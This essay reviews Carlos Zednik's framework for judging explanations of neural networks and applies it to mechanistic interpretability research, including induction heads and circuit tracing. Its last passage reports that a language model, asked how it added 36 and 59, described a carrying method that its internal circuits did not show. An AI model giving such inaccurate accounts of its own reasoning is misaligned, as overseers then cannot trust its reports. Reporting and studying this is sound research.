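# Carlos Zednik's levels of explanation and mechanistic interpretability

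## Zednik's framework: opacity, stakeholders and Marr's levels

Carlos Zednik is a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology who works on the explanation of biological and artificial intelligence. According to his staff profile, *Carlos Zednik*, he studied computer science and philosophy before writing a doctorate on the philosophical foundations of cognitive science.

Zednik's main proposal about AI concerns explainable AI, the research programme that develops techniques for finding out why machine-learning systems do what they do. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) observes that the programme has many techniques but no agreed standard for judging whether any of them explains anything. He proposes one, taken from the standards that cognitive scientists apply to minds and brains. Mechanistic interpretability is an obvious candidate for assessment by this standard, since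 *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) characterises the field by its search for the mechanisms by which a model works. Zednik's paper does not mention the field by name, so any verdict on it is an application of his standard, not a claim he makes in the paper.

At the start, Zednik also limits his scope to attempts to explain a system after somebody has built or deployed it. He leaves aside the work of researchers who try to avoid opaque systems by changing machine learning methods so that the results are understandable from the outset.

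In the first draft of *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik promised a "general-purpose recipe", a step-by-step procedure for making a system transparent. In the second draft, the recipe became a "normative framework", and the abstract named David Marr, a neuroscientist of vision, as its model. The journal published the paper online in 2019 and in print in 2021. The published abstract replaces Marr with "accounts of explanation in cognitive science", although his phrase "levels of analysis" remains among the keywords. The notation and the worked example below come from the second draft.

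### The parts of a network

A neural network is a large calculation made up of many small ones. Each small calculation happens in a unit, which takes in numbers, combines them and passes on a single result, its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and connections carry activations from one layer to the next. Every connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the activation it carries, so it determines how strongly one unit affects another. Engineers choose the overall design, a learning algorithm and a set of examples, but the algorithm sets the weights, adjusting them until the network's outputs are good enough. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

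Most language models also contain attention heads. For each position in a text, an attention head computes which other positions are relevant and brings information over from them.

Researchers hope to find features and circuits inside a trained network. A feature is a property that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, which means a characteristic pattern across many units. A circuit is a group of heads and units, with the connections between them, that researchers think performs an identifiable computation.

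### Opacity

A network's developers can read every weight, but because the parameters interact nonlinearly, they often cannot tell whether changing one weight will transform the network's behaviour or make no visible difference. They must therefore lack something other than access to the parameters, and Zednik draws on the philosophy of science to explain what that is.

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time when the agent does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". He worried that no human could examine and justify every step between a scientific simulation's underlying model and its output. Zednik keeps the definition but replaces "process" with "system", and is concerned instead with whether a given person can explain what the system did.

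On this definition nothing is opaque in itself. A system is opaque to someone, at some time, and what counts as a relevant element can differ from one person to the next. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader regards a step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to count. Beyond that he says only that relevance depends on the kind of process. Zednik fills the gap. An element, for him, is something like a step in turning inputs into outputs, or a momentary change of state, and it is epistemically relevant when the agent can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. (His wording also requires that the agent already know the element. That can't be quite right, since then nobody could ever fail to know a relevant one. The sensible reading is that the agent could cite the element after learning of it.)

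Zednik deliberately leaves the word "explain" open. One person might explain a computer's behaviour by the magnetisation of its hardware registers, another by the binary strings it manipulates, and a third by the goal that one of those strings represents. He holds that all three explanations are legitimate and that the elements they cite are equally real. But they are not equally useful to everyone, and in the rest of the framework he tries to specify which are useful to whom.

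Humphreys also describes essential opacity, where the nature of the agent makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. Zednik takes "impossible" in a practical sense, as a result of limited time, money and computing power, so better techniques can reduce what is impossible to know. Because the definition requires knowing "all" the relevant elements, one unknown element is enough to make a system opaque. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* argues that opacity comes in degrees. Zednik seems to need a similar view, because he calls a system "suitably transparent" once a person knows enough to do a particular job.

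Zednik takes his list of roles from *Interpretable to Whom?*, in which the computer scientists Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish six that an agent can have in relation to a machine-learning system. Creators build and maintain the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs. Executors use those outputs to help make decisions, and decision-subjects are affected by those decisions. Data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train the system. Examiners audit or investigate it. One person can hold several roles at once. For example, someone planning a drive on a smartphone is an operator, an executor and a decision-subject.

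Zednik borrows the roles from Tomsett and colleagues but defines transparency differently. They call a system transparent to the extent that it provides information about its internal workings and its training data. Zednik uses transparency to mean the opposite of opacity, so it also depends on the person. If a company published every weight of its network, the network would be quite transparent by the definition in *Interpretable to Whom?* but might remain opaque, in Zednik's sense, to nearly everybody.

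### Marr's levels and the four questions

Marr's account of explanation grew out of his disappointment with neurophysiology. By the early 1970s neurophysiologists had found single cells that respond to edges, to hands, and (in the frog's retina) to small dark moving spots like insects. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) recalls sharing the excitement and then noticing that something was missing. If somebody found a "grandmother cell", which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, he writes, we would know that the cell exists, but not why it does or how a brain could construct it from the cells already discovered. He argued that people who really knew the answers could program them on a computer, and finding a hand-detector had not enabled anyone to program one.

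Marr separated three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what a system does and why that suits its environment, the algorithmic level covers how the system turns inputs into outputs, and the implementational level covers how its states and steps are physically realised. His example was a supermarket cash register. It adds, which is the appropriate way to turn the items' prices into a bill. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that whether the machine represents numbers in Arabic, Roman or binary form is a matter for the algorithmic level.

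Both the number of Marr's levels and their meaning are open to dispute. Marr (1976) had counted four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, with separate levels for the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed and the hardware that realises them. In *Marr's Three Levels*, the philosopher McClamrock (1991) finds the three-level scheme promising but misleading. Bechtel and Shagrir object that many readers take the computational level to state only which function a system computes. This reading omits Marr's question of why the system computes that function, which they think can be answered only by looking outside the system.

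Zednik's earlier handbook chapter, *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, recasts Marr's three levels as four questions about what a system does, why, how and where. "Where" is Zednik's own translation of Marr's implementational question, which Bozak (2000), in *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, reproduces as "How can the representation and algorithm be realized physically?" Zednik reads this as a request to locate operations in components, and what may count as a location becomes important later.

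*Solving the Black Box Problem* gives each question a formal counterpart:

- **What** does the system do? The answer is a function *f* that takes each input state of the system to an output state.
- **Why** does it do that? The answer is a regularity *f′* in the environment, between the things that the input and output states stand for, together with a demonstration that *f* tracks *f′*.
- **How** does it do it? The answer gives the intermediate states *s*₁, *s*₂, … *s*ₙ and the transitions between them, *s*ᵢ → *s*ⱼ, that lead from input state to output state.
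- **Where** does this happen? The answer gives the physical components *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₘ that realise the states and perform the transitions.

The relation between *f* and *f′* is the least familiar part, and Bechtel and Shagrir illustrate it with an example from the brainstem. A group of nerve cells there receives signals that code the velocity of the eyes and sends out signals that code their position. The cells therefore integrate, which is *f*. Outside the cells, the distance an eye has moved is the integral of its velocity over time, which is *f′*. This match explains why the cells integrate rather than, for instance, multiply, because no other operation would send the eyes to the right place.

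*Mechanisms in Cognitive Science* describes a difficulty specific to how-questions, which is that there are usually many ways to compute the same function. Knowing *f* perfectly, and even knowing that it tracks *f′*, does not reveal the system's intermediate states, so answering a how-question requires evidence about the inside of the system.

### Why cognitive science

One might ask why a theory of vision should govern the explanation of software. Zednik points to two likenesses. Animals and trained networks can both be viewed as systems that transform inputs into outputs in a systematic way, and both are opaque: nobody fully knows why they do what they do, or how. He adds that Marr himself used an engineered device to explain his levels, and that even the people around a cash register roughly fit the six roles, with shop staff as operators, customers as decision-subjects and tax auditors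 as examiners. (There are no data-subjects, since the register learned from nobody's data.)

The reason Zednik calls most important is that different stakeholders need different knowledge, and the several questions in Marr's account can be used to sort those needs. This is a decent argument from usefulness, but it doesn't show that the methods neuroscientists use to answer how- and where-questions will work on artificial neural networks, which has to be settled case by case.

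Marr thought that a complete understanding of a system required answers at all three levels, and Zednik agrees in his handbook chapter. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, however, he divides the questions among stakeholders, most of whom need only one answered. This makes the standard easier to meet for any single stakeholder, but it also means that a technique can succeed for one and be useless to another.

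### The loan assessor

Zednik's running example, which he takes from Tomsett and colleagues, is a system that has learned from the records of earlier borrowers to estimate the risk of lending to an applicant. Its input variables include INCOME, D.O.B. and HOME_ADDRESS, and its most important output variable is RISK.

Suppose the system produces a RISK value of 0.794 for one applicant. A description of what the system does gives the RISK value it produces for each combination of inputs. This description covers only the system's own variables and their values, so it does not include the fact that 0.794 is a bad result.

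That information belongs to the why-question, which concerns features of the world such as incomes, dates of birth, addresses and the risk of default. The system may give this applicant a high risk score because people in similar circumstances have tended not to repay. If it has instead learned to link a foreign place of birth with high risk, the answer to the why-question would reveal discrimination.

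To answer the how-question, Zednik has to imagine how the system works inside. He thinks it probably sorts applicants into abstract categories of its own, through nonlinear combinations of the data, rather than merely adding up age and income with suitable weightings. For illustration, he supposes that these categories resemble character traits such as "honest", "persevering" or "foolhardy". The system would then classify an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy and therefore risky, even though the same applicant may look unremarkable to a bank employee. In the notation, "foolhardy" is one of the intermediate states *s*ᵢ, and an engineer who knew of it and of its effect on RISK could try to change it. The trait names are a convenience, since a real system's categories might not match any word we have.

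Zednik does not apply the where-question to the loan example. By his definition, an answer would identify the physical components in which the machine realises the "foolhardy" state and computes its effect on RISK. Few people would care about this for an ordinary program on ordinary hardware, and he concedes that it is tempting to dismiss such questions. His examples are self-driving cars, some of which run their neural networks on neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of nerve cells. An engineer may want to replace a particular component, or an investigator may need to recover the data a car was processing just before it crashed.

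### Who asks which question

The table gives Zednik's main assignments, with what he says can go wrong at the bank when an answer is missing.

| Role | Question | Without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the teller) | What | Enters a date of birth in the wrong format and gets a meaningless output |
| Executor (the back-office employee) | Why | Does not know that 0.794 means high risk |
| Decision-subject (the applicant) | Why | Cannot learn which factors counted in the decision |
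| Data-subject (an earlier borrower) | Why | Cannot learn which personal data the system draws on |
| Examiner (a regulator or lawyer) | Why | Cannot detect discrimination by place of birth |
| Creator (the engineer) | How and where | Cannot efficiently change the system's behaviour |

The paper does not always keep these categories separate. Creators can also use detailed answers to what-questions, for example to find inputs the system does not need. In his conclusion, Zednik assigns how-questions to examiners, though he does not argue for this separately. He also notes that data-subjects, decision-subjects and examiners may want to know where in the world a cloud provider stores and processes data, because the country determines which laws apply. This is a looser sense of "where" than the location of a state in a chip.

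For applicants and earlier borrowers, Zednik relies on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. He reads it as entitling people to learn which personal information a system represents and perhaps which factors led to a decision (he acknowledges that lawyers dispute this right), but not how the system calculates. He is persuaded by the rationale that people own their data while the company owns the data structures. This settles what people are entitled to demand, but less clearly what they need, since an applicant who suspects hidden discrimination may be unable to prove it without access to the system's workings.

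Data-subjects fit least well. As Tomsett and colleagues describe them, they want to know how their data affect the system and what would happen if they had the data deleted. Deleting the data changes nothing in a neural network until somebody retrains it. This fact concerns how the network was produced, and it is hard to express as a match between *f* and *f′*.

### Looking outward

Zednik concludes that stakeholders in most of the roles in the table need to look at the environment in which the system learned or now operates, rather than inside the system. People who talk of black boxes usually suppose that explaining a system means examining its internals.

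He illustrates this with input heatmaps, pictures that highlight the parts of an input that contributed most to an output. Layer-wise relevance propagation, one way to make them, starts from the network's final classification and works backwards. At each layer it uses the activations and weights to calculate how much each unit contributed to activity in the layer after it, until every pixel of the original image has a score. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the high-scoring pixels of one image together look like a 2. The heatmap helps explain what the network does, because it narrows *f* down to the pixels that matter. It also explains why the output was "2". The image depicts a 2, and the network responds to that. The evidence for this answer comes from the network's weights and activations, even though the answer concerns the world outside the network.

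An old story, which Zednik calls probably apocryphal, has the opposite outcome. A network correctly classifies photographs of tanks as friendly or enemy, but it does so by detecting the weather, because the friendly tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud. A description of *f* on those photographs would not reveal this fault, which appears only when someone asks which regularity in the world *f* tracks. Zednik expects that a heatmap would reveal it by highlighting the clouds.

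If the network relied on the overall brightness of the picture, responsibility would spread over the whole image and the heatmap would show no recognisable feature. Zednik admits that a heatmap answers a why-question only when the highlighted parts resemble something a person can recognise, and that machine learning is prized for picking up regularities that people miss. As a fallback, he mentions techniques that replace *f*, over a small range of inputs, with a simpler approximation such as a linear formula or a set of rules. These can be easier to read but may misdescribe the system.

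Even a perfect heatmap is of little use to an engineer repairing the tank classifier. It shows that the network should stop responding to clouds, but not which intermediate states carry the information about clouds or how altering them would affect the rest of the network. Zednik therefore turns to two techniques that work on a network's internal variables, feature-detector identification and diagnostic classification.

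## Neuroscience methods and cognitive models as routes to the algorithm

Both techniques resemble methods that neuroscientists use on brains. A neuroscientist can record a cell's activity while an animal looks at pictures, destroy some tissue to see which ability disappears, or stimulate tissue to see what the animal does. They can also train a statistical model on the animal's brain activity to decode what it is looking at. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes using these methods, together with frameworks such as Marr's, to study artificial networks.

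### Recording, lesioning, stimulation and decoding

These methods are easier to apply to a network than to a brain. A researcher can read every activation, change any of them, and run the same input again with everything else held constant. But better access does not change what each method can show.

| Method | On a network | A positive result shows | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Compare a unit's activation with features of the input or output | The unit is active when the feature is present | Whether the unit affects the output |
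| Lesioning (ablation) | Set the unit's activation to zero | The network needs the unit for some output | What the unit computes |
| Stimulation | Force the activation to a high value | The unit can bring about some output | Whether it does so in normal operation |
| Decoding | Train a second, small model to predict a quantity from many activations | The activations carry information about the quantity | Whether the network uses that information |

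Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists developed to compare patterns of brain activity. In the study they describe, researchers measured how human brains and a network trained to recognise objects responded to 118 pictures of objects. For each pair of pictures, they calculated how much the two patterns of activity differed within each system, then checked whether pairs that produced very different patterns in the network also did so in the brain. The network's layers matched successive stages of human vision. Zednik and Boelsen want to use such results to form hypotheses about the brain's algorithms. The results are only a starting point, since two systems can group pictures in the same way through different steps.

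### Trees in an image generator

Zednik calls an internal variable a feature detector if it responds reliably to a feature, is nearly alone in doing so, and significantly affects the output. His test case comes from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, who studied generative adversarial networks. These networks learn to turn random numbers into realistic pictures, for example of churches or dining rooms. (Because they draw trees rather than detect them, he notes that "feature-generators" might be a better term.)

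Bau and colleagues first recorded where in a picture each unit was active. A unit's activation in these networks is a small grid covering the picture, so they enlarged each grid to the picture's size and marked the areas where activation passed a threshold. A separate network labelled the pixels as tree, door, table and so on. They scored each pairing of a unit and a label by dividing the area where the two overlapped by the total area that either covered. One unit in a dining-room network scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint.

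A high score is only a correlation, so they then intervened. To ablate a set of units *U*, they set its activations to zero; to insert it, they set the activations to a fixed value for the kind of object in question. They defined the average causal effect of *U* on a kind of object *c* as

δ(*U* → *c*) = E[*s*_c(*x*_i)] − E[*s*_c(*x*_a)]

Here *x*_i is the picture with the units inserted, *x*_a is the picture with the units ablated, *s*_c records whether *c* is present at a location, and E is the average over pictures and locations. Most objects depended on several units, so the researchers searched for sets with a large joint effect. In the church pictures, ablating the tree units removed trees but not the buildings. In a network that generated pictures of conference rooms, ablating 20 of the 512 units in a layer removed most of the people, and ablating other sets of 20 did the same for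 curtains and windows.

They used the same method for repairs. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 units that produced visual faults, such as misplaced patches of texture. After the researchers ablated these units, human judges preferred the new pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for 20 randomly chosen units.

According to Zednik, this study has many hallmarks of a good answer to a how-question. The researchers found high-level variables and used them to improve the system, which is a typical task for a creator. He adds that if a few units on a neuromorphic chip held a detector, finding it would also answer the where-question.

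His verdict is somewhat generous. In one layer of the dining-room network, 31 units matched tables or parts of tables, so no unit was unique in the way his definition requires. When the researchers ablated the units for tables and chairs, those objects shrank in the conference rooms but rarely vanished. Bau and colleagues suspect that the network treats chairs as part of what makes a conference room.

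Their experiment with doors reveals a larger gap. When they forced the door units on at a point on a building, a door often appeared, in a size and style that suited the building. When they did the same in the sky, nothing appeared. Later layers must suppress the signal, but the researchers say they do not know how. They had found some of the intermediate states but not the transitions from those states to the picture.

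### Two ways to do a sum

Searching for feature detectors works badly when a network spreads information over many units, which Zednik thinks is probably common. For such cases he turns to diagnostic classifiers, the small models used for decoding. *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) introduced them to study networks that solve bracketed sums one symbol at a time.

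Zednik illustrates the problem with (5-((2-3)+7)). The recursive strategy finishes each bracket before using its result: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total and flips the signs as the brackets require: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Both give −1, so the final answer doesn't show which strategy a network uses. But just after the 3, a recursive system should hold −1 and a cumulative system should hold 6.

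Hupkes and colleagues looked for these intermediate values in their best gated recurrent network, a type that can adjust what it keeps in memory from one symbol to the next. (Zednik describes the study as one of simple recurrent networks, an older type that the researchers also trained but did not analyse in this way.) They used the activations of the network's 15 hidden units to train classifiers to predict the values that each strategy requires. The classifiers were linear, so they could read out a value but were too simple to work out the sum themselves. On 5,000 expressions of nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and required values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one.

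The cumulative strategy still did not fit the network perfectly. In an expression such as (5-(2-(3-7))), all the brackets close at the end, so a cumulative system never uses the signs it has stored. Such expressions should be easy, yet the classifiers did poorly on them and very well on expressions whose brackets open at the start. The decoded total also changed slightly at every symbol, whereas the strategy's total often stays constant for several symbols. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy, but they compared only two candidates, so a third might fit better.

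Zednik accepts that the method helps to answer how-questions, and even that it can trace the program a network runs. But he notes that researchers must already know which programs the network might be running, and that a successful classifier shows only that the information is somewhere in the network. His main objection is that it is unclear how anyone could use a classifier's outputs to change what the network does, whereas researchers can switch a feature detector on or off.

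Other researchers had already found a way to change a network's activations using a linear classifier. The classifier's weights define a direction along which a researcher can push the activations. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), a team that included Hupkes and Zuidema, did something close to this in *Under the Hood*. They trained classifiers to read from a language model's activations whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. They then used the classifiers to adjust the activations during difficult sentences, and the model became better at choosing the right form of the verb. Decoding alone leaves open whether the network uses the decoded information, and a change in the output after such an adjustment is evidence that it does.

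### The microprocessor objection

Researchers can steer a system without knowing its algorithm. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the Apple I's 3,510-transistor processor, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

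They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to some games but not to others. The transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game, though a careless researcher might conclude from these results that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong.

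Recording the transistors' activity was misleading too. The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting it. They had more success when they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals. Some of these matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Even so, the results fell far short of the explanation engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and has an arithmetic unit operate on numbers held in registers.

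This is a serious objection to relying on interventions. Someone could use the Donkey Kong transistor to disable only that game and still know almost nothing about how the processor runs it.

The work divided neuroscientists. Jonas told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that some listeners at a workshop had accused him of attacking a straw man. The paper itself contains part of a reply. Jonas and Kording accept that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation instead of running a game, which uses many of the chip's functions at once. They add that a researcher with the right hypothesis about the chip's structure could test it fairly easily, for example by looking for an adder. The study of bracketed sums meets both conditions, since its networks had one narrow task and the researchers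 specified the candidate strategies in advance.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, gives a different reply. Engineers design a computer in separate layers, so a game does not depend on the details of the transistors. Training a neural network involves no such separation, because the learning algorithm adjusts the weights directly and gradually, according to how well the whole network performs. The essayist suspects that this ties internal variables more closely to things in the world, which would explain why researchers find many more meaningful units in networks than in chips. The tree units fit this suggestion, but the essayist offers it as a guess. The essayist also concedes that nobody can yet explain a brain or a language model as clearly as we can explain how turning a key starts an engine.

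Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that little empirical evidence shows the standard tools quickly find what neuroscientists are looking for, and proposes testing them on artificial networks. Until such tests exist, the safest conclusion from the microprocessor is that data and interventions are much more useful to someone who already has a hypothesis about the algorithm.

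### Cognitive models

Cognitive scientists have long needed ways to come up with such hypotheses. In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) argue that explainable AI should adopt the cognitive scientists' approach. They focus on trust, which they think requires both predicting and controlling a system. For example, a bank needs to predict that its credit-scoring system will treat women and men equally, and a carmaker whose vision system overlooks cyclists needs to know what to change.

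Budding and Zednik think that most existing methods provide only half of this. In top-down methods, as in psychology, researchers observe behaviour and build a simpler model that reproduces it. One such method extracts a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, from a network's inputs and outputs. The tree may predict the network's behaviour well without corresponding to anything inside the network. An explanation that the network recognises cats by their pointy ears could fit all the observations and still be false, so an engineer could not use it to work out what to alter.

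This is a change from Zednik's earlier position. Zednik and Boelsen listed tree extraction among the ways to uncover a network's algorithm, because they thought the trees copied its internal decision structure. The later view is more convincing because different algorithms can compute the same function.

Bottom-up methods resemble those of neuroscience. In feature optimisation, for example, researchers generate an artificial image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible, to find out what the unit detects. An engineer can then switch that unit off. But the images can be hard to interpret, and a unit that responds to pointy ears may not affect whether the network answers "cat". Studying a few units also reveals little about how the whole network will behave.

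A cognitive model is a mathematical or computational description of the process that produces a behaviour. It has to reproduce the behaviour, and it also has to describe a process that the system's physical parts could plausibly carry out. Because of this double constraint, Budding and Zednik argue, a good cognitive model supports both prediction and intervention. They describe two strategies for developing one:

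- **Functional analysis**, a term from the philosopher Robert Cummins, means dividing a complex ability into simpler ones, and dividing those again, until each is simple enough to match with the behaviour of a particular part. One might divide language learning into learning grammatical rules and learning relations between meanings.
- **Tools-to-theories**, a term from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, means taking an algorithm that already works in engineering, supposing that the mind uses it too, and looking for traces of it in the brain. Psychologists have done this with Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates probabilities from random samples.

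In the abstract of an earlier talk, *Toward Cognitive Models in Explainable AI* (2023), the same two philosophers had called cognitive models "elusive" in explainable AI and asked whether mechanistic interpretability was the missing link. By 2024 they considered mechanistic interpretability a promising first example of cognitive modelling, because its practitioners seem to use functional analysis. These practitioners break next-word prediction into smaller abilities, such as learning from examples in the text, and look for the part of the network responsible for each. The paper's example is the induction head, an attention head that helps continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

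### Causal abstraction

Budding and Zednik's other promising example is causal abstraction, a relation that holds between a simple causal model and a network when both respond in the same way to changes in corresponding variables. Researchers first propose the simple model, perhaps with the help of tools-to-theories, and then search the network for parts that play the same causal roles.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *X* + *Y* + *Z*, and a simple model of it first computes *S*₁ = *X* + *Y*, then *S*₂ = *S*₁ + *Z*. If the network works this way, some location *L*₁ inside it should hold *S*₁. Researchers can test this by exchanging activations between two runs. They run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations at *L*₁ with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. In the simple model, this changes *S*₁ from 3 to 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If *L*₁ held only *X*, the output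 would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the network outputs 12, and keeps matching the simple model over many such exchanges, the researchers have evidence that it uses the intermediate sum. A diagnostic classifier could show only that *X* + *Y* can be read from *L*₁, not that the network uses it.

The endorsement is cautious. Budding and Zednik do not claim that the developers of either method set out to build cognitive models, and they list several doubts:

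- An ability may involve so many layers that nobody can assign it to a particular structure, or interpret the result.
- An intervention on induction heads might change the intended behaviour and badly disrupt others.
- Three numbers allow few plausible algorithms, but next-word prediction might allow far too many to propose and test.

They hope that the tools-to-theories heuristic can narrow the choice of algorithm, as it has in cognitive science. That seems less likely when a network has found a solution that no engineer has thought of.

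In a related approach, Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. To have such knowledge, a model must give correct answers and also have an internal structure that meets certain conditions. One condition is, roughly, that related behaviours have a common internal cause. Budding's doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), which Zednik co-supervised, turns this idea into criteria for explaining language models' behaviour in cognitive terms.

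Not everyone counts mechanistic interpretability as cognitive modelling. The organisers of *CogInterp*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, place cognitive processes at a level between behavioural tests and mechanistic interpretability. On that view, researchers who found a circuit would still have to describe the cognitive process.

### Tests for a how-answer

Neither of Zednik's two main papers on the subject contains a checklist for answers to how-questions, but together they imply one. It does not require that every internal state have a meaning people can recognise. Zednik suggests that explainable AI might sometimes do without such meanings, and Budding and Zednik observe that many of the best cognitive models lack them. Nor does either paper specify how accurate an explanation must be. The following list combines requirements from both papers:

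1. **It names intermediate states and transitions.** Zednik asks for the steps that lead from input to output, so a list of internal features is incomplete.
2. **It is more abstract than single weights.** Both papers look for mathematical or computational descriptions, and Zednik thinks that the values of individual parameters are rarely useful.
3. **It identifies real causes.** A feature detector must affect the output, and Budding and Zednik reject explanations that fit the behaviour without describing what produces it.
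4. **It supports targeted intervention.** A creator should be able to use it to change a chosen behaviour predictably, without serious damage to others.
5. **It reproduces behaviour broadly.** Budding and Zednik want an explanation to predict what the system does across many situations, and not only how it responds to a few specific features.

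## Whether circuits and features reveal the algorithm

The induction head, which Budding and Zednik give as an example of a promising result, is a good first case for these tests. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers do this. Suppose a model splits the name "Dursley" into "Durs" and "ley". The name has appeared once in the text, and the model has just reached "Durs" again.

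1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the previous token. The position of the first "ley" therefore also holds the information that "Durs" came just before it.
2. At the second "Durs", the induction head searches for an earlier position that came right after a "Durs", and finds the first "ley".
3. It copies "ley" from that position and raises its probability as the next token.

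Induction heads work even on random tokens, so they must be following a rule and not a memorised list of phrases. The rule also predicts mistakes. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter", and a model became worse at predicting that "Potter" when it acquired induction heads during training.

This is a good how-answer for copying, with intermediate states and the steps between them. But Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. Their evidence gets weaker as models get larger. In small models built only from attention heads, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had ordinary layers of units, they considered the ablations only suggestive. They had no ablations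 for their full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, and relied mainly on the fact that induction heads appear in the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improves.

To find induction heads in large models, Olsson and colleagues defined them by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, not by the three steps above. In GPT-2 they saw signs of another way to produce the same behaviour, in which an earlier head finds the previous "Durs" and copies its position, and the induction head moves one place on from there. So a study that identifies heads by their behaviour shows what they do, but not necessarily how they do it.

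Crosbie and Shutova (2024) later ablated larger models in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They gave the models short sequences of letters, labelled "Foo" if they followed a pattern such as X H X H and "Bar" if they did not. After ten labelled examples, Llama-3-8B classified 91.3% of new sequences correctly. Ablating the 1% of heads with the strongest induction behaviour reduced accuracy to 59.7%, not far above guessing, while ablating a random 1% reduced it only to 85.9%. When they kept the heads but blocked their access to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, accuracy fell to 65.3%.

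In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters and came to a different conclusion. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a set of examples illustrates. Adding this encoding to a model's activations can make it perform the task without any examples. Since induction heads tend to score fairly high as function vector heads too, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little harm as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of harm.

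Crosbie and Shutova did not separate induction heads from function vector heads, so function vector heads may account for some of the damage the study measured. The study's letter patterns may also depend more on copying than Yin and Steinhardt's language tasks do. Induction heads are still a good explanation of how models continue repeated text, but they now seem a poor explanation of how large models learn tasks from examples, the ability that made them interesting.

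### Sparse dictionaries and circuit tracing

Few parts of a network have a function as clear as an induction head's. Single units often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers suspect this happens because a network must represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts. An explanation in terms of such units would list intermediate states that nobody could interpret or change selectively.

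Researchers developed sparse dictionaries to get around this. They train a second network to express the activations as a combination of features from a very long list, and penalise it for using many features at once. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, so it yields a list of possible states. A transcoder reproduces a layer's output from its input, which also lets researchers calculate how one feature affects another. This brings them closer to the transitions that Zednik asks for.

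Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to build a "replacement model", which substitutes features for a language model's MLP layers and keeps its attention heads. For a given prompt, they graphed the active features and their effects on one another, removed those with little influence, and tested the graph by suppressing features in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using a replacement model with 30 million features.

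One example is the sum 36 + 59, which the model computes along parallel paths. On one path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". On another, a feature for "about 36 plus about 60" activates one for "the sum is near 92". Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, its explanation was the carry-the-one method taught at school. The graph showed no such step, so asking a model for its algorithm is not a reliable way to find it.

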